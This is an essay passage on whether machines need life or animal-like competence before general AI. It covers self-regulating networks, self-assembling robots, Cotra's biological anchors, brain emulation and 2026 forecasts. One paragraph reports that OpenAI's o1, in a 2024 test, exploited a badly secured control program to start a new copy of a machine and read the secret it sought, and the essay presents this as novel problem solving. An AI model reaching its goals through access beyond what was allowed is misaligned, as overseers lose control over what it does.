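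In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested that expectation on a program without a body. A small neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits it was shown could change its learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the network's weights. A digit from 5 to 9 could raise the rate and a digit from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the program used recent images to train one copy of the network at the current rate and another at the changed rate. It kept the changed rate if the second copy recognised the images better.

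The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that pictures of nines might count as zeros. With a swap about every 100 images, the accuracy of an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. With few or no swaps, the self-regulating network did slightly worse. It also tended to keep its learning rate high after the swaps became less frequent.

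Vulnerability probably did not produce the gain. Man and colleagues say that misreading a digit can lead the network to misjudge how the digit will affect it. But in their outline of the program, the learning rate changes according to the network's guess, not the true digit, so the network always gets the rate it has just tested. The gain may come simply from adjusting the learning rate to recent data, which does not require self-preservation. The team did not compare their program with standard methods that adjust the rate automatically.

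### Robots that take in new parts

A machine that maintains its body also needs a supply of material. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) built robots from bars called Truss Links, which can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres and have magnets at both ends. They count a process as robot metabolism only if the robot grows without physical help, except from robots made of the same parts, and receives only energy and parts from outside.

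Six links joined to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which combined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

| Shape | Links | What it can do | Average speed down a 10-degree slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 1 | Crawl forwards and backwards | 1.6 mm per second |
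| Triangle | 3 | Steer around obstacles | 0.4 mm per second |
| Diamond with tail | 6 | Get over a 25-millimetre ledge and fold itself up | Not measured |
| Tetrahedron | 6 | Topple onto obstacles | 1.8 mm per second |
| Tetrahedron with stick | 7 | Walk faster downhill | 3.0 mm per second |

The stick made the tetrahedron 66.5 per cent faster. Each step covered less ground, but took 16 seconds instead of 36. The robot also became much less consistent and tended to turn off course.

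Some robots that broke apart after falling off a 30-centimetre ledge re-formed, though several attempts failed. The tetrahedron could also replace a dead link. When a link's battery runs low, its magnets retract so that it drops off. In one demonstration, the robot attached itself to a spare link, shed the old one, and toppled over twice to position itself to pick up the new one.

In all these experiments, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, either directly or by starting short programmed movements. The operator formed the first tetrahedron only after many attempts and changes to the obstacle and the carpet. When Wyder and colleagues gave simulated links random commands instead, the diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of 2,000 runs, but the tetrahedron never did. The robots therefore gained new ways of moving and a means of repair, but no ability to sense damage or decide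 what to do about it. They also depend on people to make the links and charge the batteries, whereas an animal makes its own cells from food.

### The argument that algorithms cannot be agents

For some theorists this last difference is decisive. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that only a system that continually makes and repairs itself can be an agent. Such a system has needs, so some things are good for it and others bad. An algorithm, meaning any procedure that a general-purpose computer can carry out, has no needs, so nothing matters to it. They then argue that this limits what algorithms can do:

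1. A general agent must be able to find new uses for things, as organisms do.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and relations built into it, openly or implicitly, and with what follows from them.
4. An algorithm therefore cannot find truly new uses, so no algorithmic system, including a robot, can be a general agent.

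Their main example is a car's engine block, which can also serve as a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. Someone who knows that it makes a good paperweight can't infer from this that it can crack a coconut. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and happens to bump into the engine block. The robot might detect that the block is hard and sharp, but it would not know that this matters. It also could not tell that it was making progress, because most of the necessary steps do not bring partial success.

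### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of some animals, such as the crows that joined sticks together to reach food. Roli and colleagues infer, rather than observe, that even bacteria must have a limited form of this ability, because evolution had to start from something. Much of what animals do well, such as keeping their footing or following a smell, doesn't require finding a new use for anything, so machines could have a good deal of animal-like competence even if the argument succeeded.

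The second premise is plausible, but a machine does not need a list of uses if it can try things and keep what works. Ashby's homeostat had a fixed list of settings, yet it found one that suited the glass fibre, which nobody had listed in advance. Animals also meet an unlimited variety of situations with a fixed set of muscles.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which can mean two things. If it means that programmers must supply the possible uses, it is false. In 2019, Bowen Baker and his colleagues at OpenAI reported on simulated teams that played hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps. Their only goal was to hide or to find the other team. Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters and the seekers learned to climb into them using ramps. Some seekers learned to ride on a moving box, which the researchers had not known their simulation allowed.

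AI agents based on language models do this too, and much faster. In a test that OpenAI reported in 2024, its model o1 had to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model took a route nobody had planned. It found a badly secured control program on the network, used it to start a new copy of the computer, and had that copy print the secret text it was looking for.

Roli and colleagues anticipated such cases. They reply that unpredictable behaviour can still follow entirely from a program, and that designers implicitly define what a learning system can find when they choose its goal, data and training method. On this second reading, neither the hide-and-seek players nor o1 discovered anything new, because the simulation already allowed box riding and o1 had been trained on much text about computer networks. But by the same standard, the laws of physics already allowed a crow to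 join two sticks, and the crow had handled sticks before. The premise is true of algorithms only if "built in" is defined so broadly that it seems to cover animals as well.

The theorists might answer that an organism's past has shaped its organisation, whereas an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs. A commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that this is just memory, which language models have in their learned weights and in the text of the current conversation. The objection works against the claim about inputs, but not against the further point that a living thing must keep rebuilding itself. The theorists still need to show why rebuilding matters for finding new uses.

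The coconut robot raises a practical problem because a search guided by closeness to a goal often gets stuck. One answer is open-ended search, which rewards novelty instead. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze with many dead ends. Selecting the controllers that got nearest to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting those that ended up somewhere new succeeded in 39. But the researchers had defined "new" as a new place in the maze, and a robot in a real workshop could find endless new things to do that are unrelated to coconuts.

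Simulated evolution provides better support for the theorists. Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, describes Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for computing time. Soon parasites evolved. They were less than half the size of the original program and used larger programs to copy themselves. Yet Roli and colleagues point out that Tierra and its successors have always stopped becoming more complex, while life on Earth has kept producing new forms. They attribute this to a lack of real agency. The simulated worlds were also tiny and simple compared with the Earth, which could also explain the difference, and no experiment has distinguished between the two explanations.

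The same paper says that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against this, although a mathematician worked with it. *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* (Kirkpatrick, 2025) similarly argues that some theorems lie outside the logic of artificial computers. However, a theorem that cannot be proved from one set of axioms may follow from a stronger set, which a computer can use just as a mathematician does.

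Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion with Gödel's proof that no consistent set of rules captures all the truths of arithmetic, but concede that mathematicians rarely run into the exceptions. Engineers could likewise extend a program whenever they found a behaviour it lacked, though they would never finish. Roli and colleagues also concede that experiments might not distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing. A machine that imitated a squirrel that well would have the competence engineers want, even if it had no real agency.

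### Is some ingredient missing?

In *The Deep Question*, Rodney Brooks says that lifelike machines do not come close to living things in robustness and performance. His 2001 essay gives four possible reasons: researchers might have a few numbers wrong, their models might be too simple, their computers might be too slow, or they might be missing something that nobody had yet imagined.

To explain the last possibility, Brooks imagines a simulation of elastic balls written by someone who does not know about mass. The balls would fall correctly, and the mistake would show only when they collided. In biology, the missing ingredient might be an undiscovered property of living matter, which he calls "new stuff", or just a new mathematical idea. His example of such an idea is computation. Scientists who had never heard of it could measure a working computer's signals for years without understanding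 what the computer did. A year later, in *Living Machines* (2002), he observed that scientists more or less know how a bacterium works but have no real idea how to build a living machine.

Some of his examples turned out to need no new ingredient. He thought it unlikely that using five layers of artificial neurons instead of three would make much difference, and he listed object recognition among the things that computer vision could hardly do. The network behind the 2012 breakthrough in object recognition had eight layers. Its type already existed in 2001, but it was trained on far more pictures with much more computing power. He was right that brute-force search alone would not be enough to master Go. The program that beat a leading player in 2016 combined search with trained neural networks.

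This does not rule out a missing ingredient elsewhere, but nobody has identified one. Researchers already know much of what their roundworm models lack, such as synapse strengths and the effects of neuropeptides. They would have better reason to suspect something unknown if a model with all those measurements still failed.

### Skill, robustness and goals

People who say machines need life may mean they need it for skill, for robustness, or for having goals of their own. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

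The evidence is against the claim that a machine must be alive to be skilled. Non-living machines run faster than people, fold shirts and fly home by sight. They still lack many animal skills, but no experiment has shown that they lack any of these because they are not alive. Being alive is also not enough to make a machine skilled, since xenobots are alive and can do very little.

Robustness over minutes or hours does not require life. In simulations from 2000 that Man and colleagues cite, light-seeking robots recovered after the experimenter inverted their vision. In 2015 Antoine Cully and his colleagues damaged the legs of a real six-legged robot, which found a new way to walk in under two minutes by testing gaits that a program had prepared in simulation. Over years, a machine also has to replace worn parts. Animals do this themselves, but robots have so far needed people to do it for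 them. The Truss Links suggest that robots could take over some of this work without being made of living matter, which would be most useful where no technician can reach them.

Whether a machine can have goals of its own depends partly on what "goals of its own" means. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. If self-manufacture is part of the definition, no present robot qualifies, however it behaves. A rat did not choose its hunger, so the fact that programmers chose a robot's goals is not enough to show that the goals aren't its own. A better reason to distinguish animals from machines is that a rat will die if it ignores its hunger, while the homeostat loses nothing when a magnet swings too far. A robot that had to find its own electricity and spare parts would fall somewhere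 in between.

An essay in The Transmitter defines agency in a way that is easier to test, as pursuing goals without supervision over long periods. This requires balancing competing objectives. For example, a mouse that raids a pantry day after day has to find food without getting caught. On this view, engineers need to learn how animals combine their drives, and a machine might combine drives in the same way without a metabolism.

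Most useful machines do not need goals of their own, and giving them some could be dangerous. Man and colleagues ask what could go wrong with robots built for self-preservation, and suggest also giving them feelings that let them understand others' interests. Nobody has shown that this would work. Roli and colleagues warn that people might not be able to control an artificial general intelligence that chose its own goals, and they think this lack of control would defeat the purpose of building it.

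## From animals to forecasts of general AI

Roli and colleagues think that no algorithm can ever be a general agent. A more common argument accepts that engineers may one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but concludes that they are nowhere near it because they still cannot build a convincing squirrel. It has two premises:

1. Engineers must give a machine animal-like competence before they can build AGI.
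2. They cannot do that without biological knowledge that nobody has yet.

If general AI requires animal-like competence first, and engineers cannot build that competence until biologists understand how animals produce it, then AGI has to wait for biologists. Forty years of work on the roundworm suggest a long wait. The conclusion depends on both premises, and few people defend the whole argument. Most well-known researchers who think animal-like competence must come first do not think engineers have to wait for biologists.

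### Cats, squirrels and toddlers

The usual reason for putting animals first is how long each stage of evolution took. Rodney Brooks pointed out in 1991 that life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, but less than 20 million to get from the first great apes to people. He concluded that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and react to the world.

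Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a similar case with cats. In 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he wrote that before anyone worried about controlling superhuman AI, researchers needed at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He has since left Meta to found a company, AMI. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end and is instead building "world models", programs that predict how their surroundings will change, including as a result of their own actions. A cat needs something similar to judge a jump. LeCun wants machines to learn such models from data, so his approach does not require biologists to explain first how a cat's brain works.

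Richard Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal-difference learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a thin layer on top. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. In his view, they mainly lack the ability to keep learning from their own experience.

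Yet Sutton wants to borrow very little from biology. In a July 2026 speech reported by 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, he said that researchers should look for the basic principles of intelligence and not be misled by the details of human minds. An interview in 金 (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, gives an example of such a principle. A baby works on a toy for as long as it is learning something, then gets bored and turns to another. Sutton proposes rewarding a machine for its progress in learning. This should help with the curious agents that kept watching a television with random pictures, since they could never get better at predicting the pictures and so would earn no reward for watching.

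These researchers also disagree about what machines are missing. Sutton complains that many people think of a world model as a simulator of low-level physics. He wants a model for answering questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" Brooks calls it "wacky" to spend millions training a program to extract a world model from video games when the games' source code already contains one.

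Anthony Zador and his NeuroAI colleagues come closest to holding both premises. But they recommend working up from worms to primates as the most promising route, without claiming it is the only one.

Brooks also thinks something is missing, though not only biology. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he calls the artificial neurons in today's networks "extraordinarily primitive" compared with what neuroscientists have learned since 1960. He expects researchers to have several candidate replacements by 2036, but no clear winner. But he says robots cannot help a frail person out of bed because of unsolved problems in design, materials and force sensing, which are mostly matters for engineers.

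### Moravec's ladder

Several forecasters have used animals as milestones. In the late 1990s Hans Moravec, after whom the paradox is named, published a timetable for robots that climbed from lizard to human in four steps. He based it on computing power, which he estimated from the retina. He reckoned that a computer would need about a billion (10⁹) instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as a human retina does. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, so matching all of it should take

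10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Smaller brains would need correspondingly less. Moravec then used the trend in computer prices to work out when each level would be affordable.

| Date | Level | What Moravec expected of robots | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | Do simple household chores by following programs | Robot vacuum cleaners were common, but did only one chore |
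| 2020 | Mouse | Learn on the job from reward and punishment | Robots learned this way mainly in simulations, before they started work |
| 2030 | Monkey | Rehearse tasks in a simulated world | Engineers already trained walking robots in simulation by 2020 |
| 2040 | Human | Reason abstractly | AI could prove famous theorems by 2026, but not reliably tidy a room |

The computing power came earlier than Moravec forecast. In 2020 a single data-centre chip, Nvidia's A100, could perform about 3 × 10¹⁴ simple operations per second, three times his figure for a human brain. The comparison is loose because the chip reaches that speed only on low-precision arithmetic. The order of abilities also differed from his forecast. Abstract reasoning, which he put at the top of the ladder, arrived before a robot that could reliably do a range of household chores. His own paradox, that reasoning is easier for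 computers than perception and movement, might have suggested this order, but for the ladder he assumed that machines would repeat evolution's sequence.

### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about robots, AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to review it every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He gave his latest verdicts in mid-2026 (Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

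| Prediction | Brooks's date | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: large language models, in 2023 |
| A robot that gets around almost any US home, shown in a laboratory | Not before 2026 | Not yet shown, according to Brooks |
| A robot that delivers a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Not before 2028 | Scored as correct 18 months early |
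| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Scored as correct 18 months early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| An AI system with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands its own and people's existence as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

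Brooks uses "continuing existence" to mean that no day is a repeat of another, whereas he says that every day is a repeat for all current AI systems. The mouse therefore stands for memory and learning more than for whiskers and running. He writes of the dog, "many think we are already there; I say we are not at all there".

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. For instance, he had expected talking assistants with long-term memory to be in use by 2025. He compared robots with children rather than experts. A four-year-old can open an unfamiliar door and close it safely behind them, and a nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's job if the parcels were lighter. He had seen no robot do anything close to either.

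Brooks's record deserves some credit, because many people in 2018 thought his dates were absurdly pessimistic. But a "no earlier than" prediction is easier to get right than an exact date, because it fails only if the event happens too soon. A forecaster who chose 2100 for everything would have made no errors so far. Brooks also grades his own predictions. In 2026 he complained that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure's trials in 30 rented homes partly address this complaint, although they tested tidying, bed-making and towel-folding rather than steps and narrow gaps.

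The list also gives only limited support to the view that AGI must come after animal-like machines. Brooks predicted when robots would reach the level of a mouse or a dog, and he may be right, but he did not predict that AGI software would have to come after such robots.

### Measuring AGI in brains, genomes and worms

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used quantities from nature to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. These "biological anchors" became the best-known basis for AI forecasts in the early 2020s. The forum essay *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* summarises them.

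| Anchor | Operations needed (2020 methods) | What it assumes engineers have |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁷ | A learning method about as good as a newborn's brain |
| Neural network | 10³² to 10³⁷ | A network as powerful as the brain, trained with the methods of 2020 |
| Genome | 10³³ | The same, but with only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | Nothing but the ability to repeat evolution's search |

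The lifetime anchor starts from a rough estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations. Biological systems tend to be more efficient than engineered ones, and a correction for this raises the figure to 10²⁷.

For the genome anchor, Cotra used the amount of information in human DNA, about 750 million bytes. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the time since neurons appeared by the number of animals alive and the activity in each nervous system. Most animals have been tiny, so she took a worm as typical:

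10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second = 10⁴¹

None of the anchors requires engineers to understand how a brain works. They are based on the assumption that more computation can make up for missing knowledge. If engineers can write down a learning method as good as the one a baby inherits, they need only enough computation for one lifetime of learning. Engineers who know nothing about what the baby inherits need enough to repeat the search that produced it, which is 100 trillion times as much. If Zador is right that most animal skill is inherited, the estimate would therefore be higher than the lifetime anchor, unless biologists could describe what is inherited.

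Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two or three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest project would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of US output. After weighting the anchors, she estimated a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by about 2052. Using the evolution anchor alone, the chance reached 50 per cent in about 2090.

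According to the forum essay, 10⁴¹ is far too low for a repeat of evolution. Natural selection acts on whole animals in their surroundings, so a faithful repeat would have to simulate bodies, food and weather as well as neurons. The essay suggests counting one operation per second for every relevant atom and gives a total of 10⁷⁰, but its own figures multiply to only 10⁶⁰. Either number would put a full repeat out of reach, though this matters only if engineers have no better method than repeating evolution.

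### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in December 2021. He argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Counting operations seems more sensible only because computation is closer to what we think intelligence is made of. AGI might need far less computation than a brain or far more, depending on how good its algorithm is.

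Yudkowsky also pointed to earlier forecasts that had failed. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and that a supercomputer would match it by 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, but no human-like AI appeared. Yudkowsky added an old observation that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about thirty years away, whatever the year, as Cotra did with a date 32 years away.

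Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were useful for setting rough bounds, not for picking a year. This is a fair defence of the method, because if AI needs no more than a given amount of computation, it should arrive by the time that amount is affordable. But the bounds run from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹, which allows almost any date this century.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest.

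### How much computation the models of 2026 used

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new benchmark records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026) adds that this count includes reinforcement learning after the main training, and quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less". A commenter there thinks the company's largest models probably used more.

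These numbers are lower than any of Cotra's main estimates. Six years of algorithmic improvement at the rate she assumed would divide the lifetime anchor by four to eight, to about 1.3–2.5 × 10²⁶. She also assumed that better algorithms could never reduce it below 10²⁶, a tenth of its 2020 value. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore took less compute to train than the minimum she allowed for her median lifetime estimate. The other anchors start at 10³², a million times that minimum.

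This shows that AI can do original mathematics with less computation than the most optimistic anchor required for transformative AI. It does not show that the anchors were wrong, because the models of 2026 may not yet be transformative in Cotra's sense. One likely reason for the lower computation, which none of the anchors took into account, is that the models learned from text. Unlike a newborn, which has to make sense of the world from scratch, a language model learns from what many millions of people have already worked out and written down.

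Kaplan's data also support Yudkowsky's point that the amount of computation is a poor guide to ability. Text prediction normally improves with more computation, but three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training. Their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities still rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a method with roots in experiments on cats and dogs.

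### Could someone copy a brain first?

Brain emulation would avoid the need to understand intelligence. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define an emulation as a model that produces the same behaviour as a brain by the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to produce the same behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that is not in the diary, the model would probably invent a memory of it, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not.

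Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original roundworm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent maps of larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, largely because AI now traces most of the cells. The table shows what mapping other brains would cost at the zebrafish price.

| Brain | Neurons | Cost of a map at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|
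| Fruit fly | 160,000 | $16 million |
| Mouse | About 70 million | $7 billion |
| Human | About 86 billion | $8.6 trillion |

This simple multiplication probably underestimates the cost for mammals, because their neurons are larger and more intricate, so people have to correct more of the software's mistakes. But the price per neuron has fallen 165-fold in about forty years. Another fall of the same size over the next forty years would bring the cost of a human map down to about $52 billion in the 2060s.

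Even then, the map would not include the strengths and timing that the worm researchers lacked for so long. No method can yet record every spike from at least 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In mice, researchers can follow about a million cortical neurons, or roughly one in seventy of the neurons in the brain, but the technique is usually too slow to show single spikes. Since 2008 the effective amount of data from such recordings has grown about a hundredfold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording in larger brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future, so researchers will need ways to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules.

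Computing power is less of a problem. A single graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system, and large clusters have run very simplified networks that approach the size of a human brain. For mammal brains, the limits are memory and the speed of the connections between processors. A far more serious problem is that nobody knows which details an emulation needs. Gap junctions, neuropeptides, hormones and non-neuronal cells called glia may all matter. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend collecting every kind of data from the same individual worms, flies and zebrafish, and finding out which details make a difference before anyone tries to emulate a mouse brain.

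An emulation of a human brain would count as AGI on most definitions, so it is a route to AGI that depends entirely on biological data. It is unlikely to be the first route to succeed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and nobody has yet emulated the worm. Emulation could still come first if progress in AI stalled for decades. AI might also speed up the mapping and modelling enormously, but AI good enough to make human emulation feasible soon would probably be close to AGI already.

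### Has AI skipped the animals?

By late 2026 AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported, and had solved other famous open problems in mathematics. AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. None of these systems could climb a tree, and most had no body. Their achievements would be unexpected if reasoning were a thin layer that engineers could add only after building an animal.

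Someone who thinks machines need animal-like competence first could reply that language models derive their competence from animals, because people with bodies wrote the text used to train them. A sentence about a cup falling off a table reflects its author's experience of cups and tables. This is probably true, and it may explain why language models contain so much information about the physical world without having interacted with it. But it implies only that some embodied creature had to exist first, and people already did, so engineers did not need to build another one.

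Another reply is that proofs and programs are special because a computer can check them, so a model can try thousands of approaches in training and learn from the ones that pass. Running a school or nursing a patient gives slower and vaguer feedback. This seriously limits what the mathematical results show, but a machine with an excellent body would get the same slow, vague feedback on those tasks.

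The strongest reply depends on the claim about learning, not the one about bodies. A squirrel adjusts its behavior to what it experienced the day before, while most AI models stop changing when their training ends and can carry new information only in notes they keep or the text of the current conversation. A network that continues to train on new material tends to lose old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this is "totally curable". Brooks's mouse prediction concerns the same gap in learning between animals and machines. Even in desk work, an AI employee that could not learn from months on the job might never replace a good human one.

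This version of the premise may well be true, but it gives much less reason to expect a long wait, because learning from experience does not obviously require new biology. Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, to solve this problem through better algorithms. AI has also gone further without solving it than one would expect from the squirrel comparison, since it can already do tasks that last a day, which require a good deal of adjustment along the way.

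### Does AGI have to make coffee?

The answer also depends on what counts as AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts, considers only jobs that are mainly non-physical. In every such job, its AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A machine could meet this standard without being able to handle objects.

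Other definitions of general AI require a machine to handle physical objects, which takes at least some animal-like competence. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a test in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about general AI that requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

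The animal-like part still need not come first. Engineers might build a system that does all desk work and only later give it a capable body, perhaps using the system to develop that body. AI has started to help with this kind of work. It traces most of the neurons in new brain maps, and Muñoz Arias used an AI coding assistant to connect two fly connectomes to simulated bodies. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and his colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to write reward formulas for simulated robots. These formulas beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, and a simulated hand trained with GPT-4's formulas learned to spin a pen.

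If AI research becomes mostly automated, gaps in our knowledge of biology might delay AGI very little, because AGI for desk work would arrive first and could then help fill those gaps. People who expect a long wait for a robotic squirrel and people who expect AGI soon could then both be partly right.

Physical experiments limit how far this can go. An AI system can design an experiment in minutes, but the worms still take time to grow. The plan to measure every influence in the worm's nervous system would take nearly two years on one set-up. Robots that learn by trial and error wear out, and Sutton is involved in a project in Beijing to build robots that can withstand months of this. More laboratories and robots would shorten the wait, but they take time and money to build. The companies may also choose to go slowly. Kaplan argues that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, because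 nobody is yet certain how to make it reliably do what people intend.

### Current forecasts

Recent forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecaster | When made | What is forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65 per cent chance before 2028 |
| Richard Sutton | July 2026 | AGI that learns from experience | Perhaps 5, 10 or 20 years |
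| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Rodney Brooks | 2018, kept in 2026 | A robot that seems like a dog | Not before 2048 |

By minimal AGI, Legg means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. He called the 65 per cent estimate provisional. He has held a similar view since at least 2011, when he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

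The panel's forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts expect it by 2039 with 25 per cent probability, by 2050 with 50 per cent and by 2065 with 75 per cent. Combining the medians gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The experts put AGI without a body at about the same date as Brooks's earliest date for a robotic dog.

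Another forecast in the same survey gives a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late. The experts also forecast results on a test by the evaluator METR, which measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80 per cent. They expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. In May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours.

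Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in a wider comparison of forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what the company heads expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

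Brooks's predictions about robots, by contrast, have been too optimistic. He was more cautious than almost anyone in 2018, but in 2026 he thought he had still expected too much.
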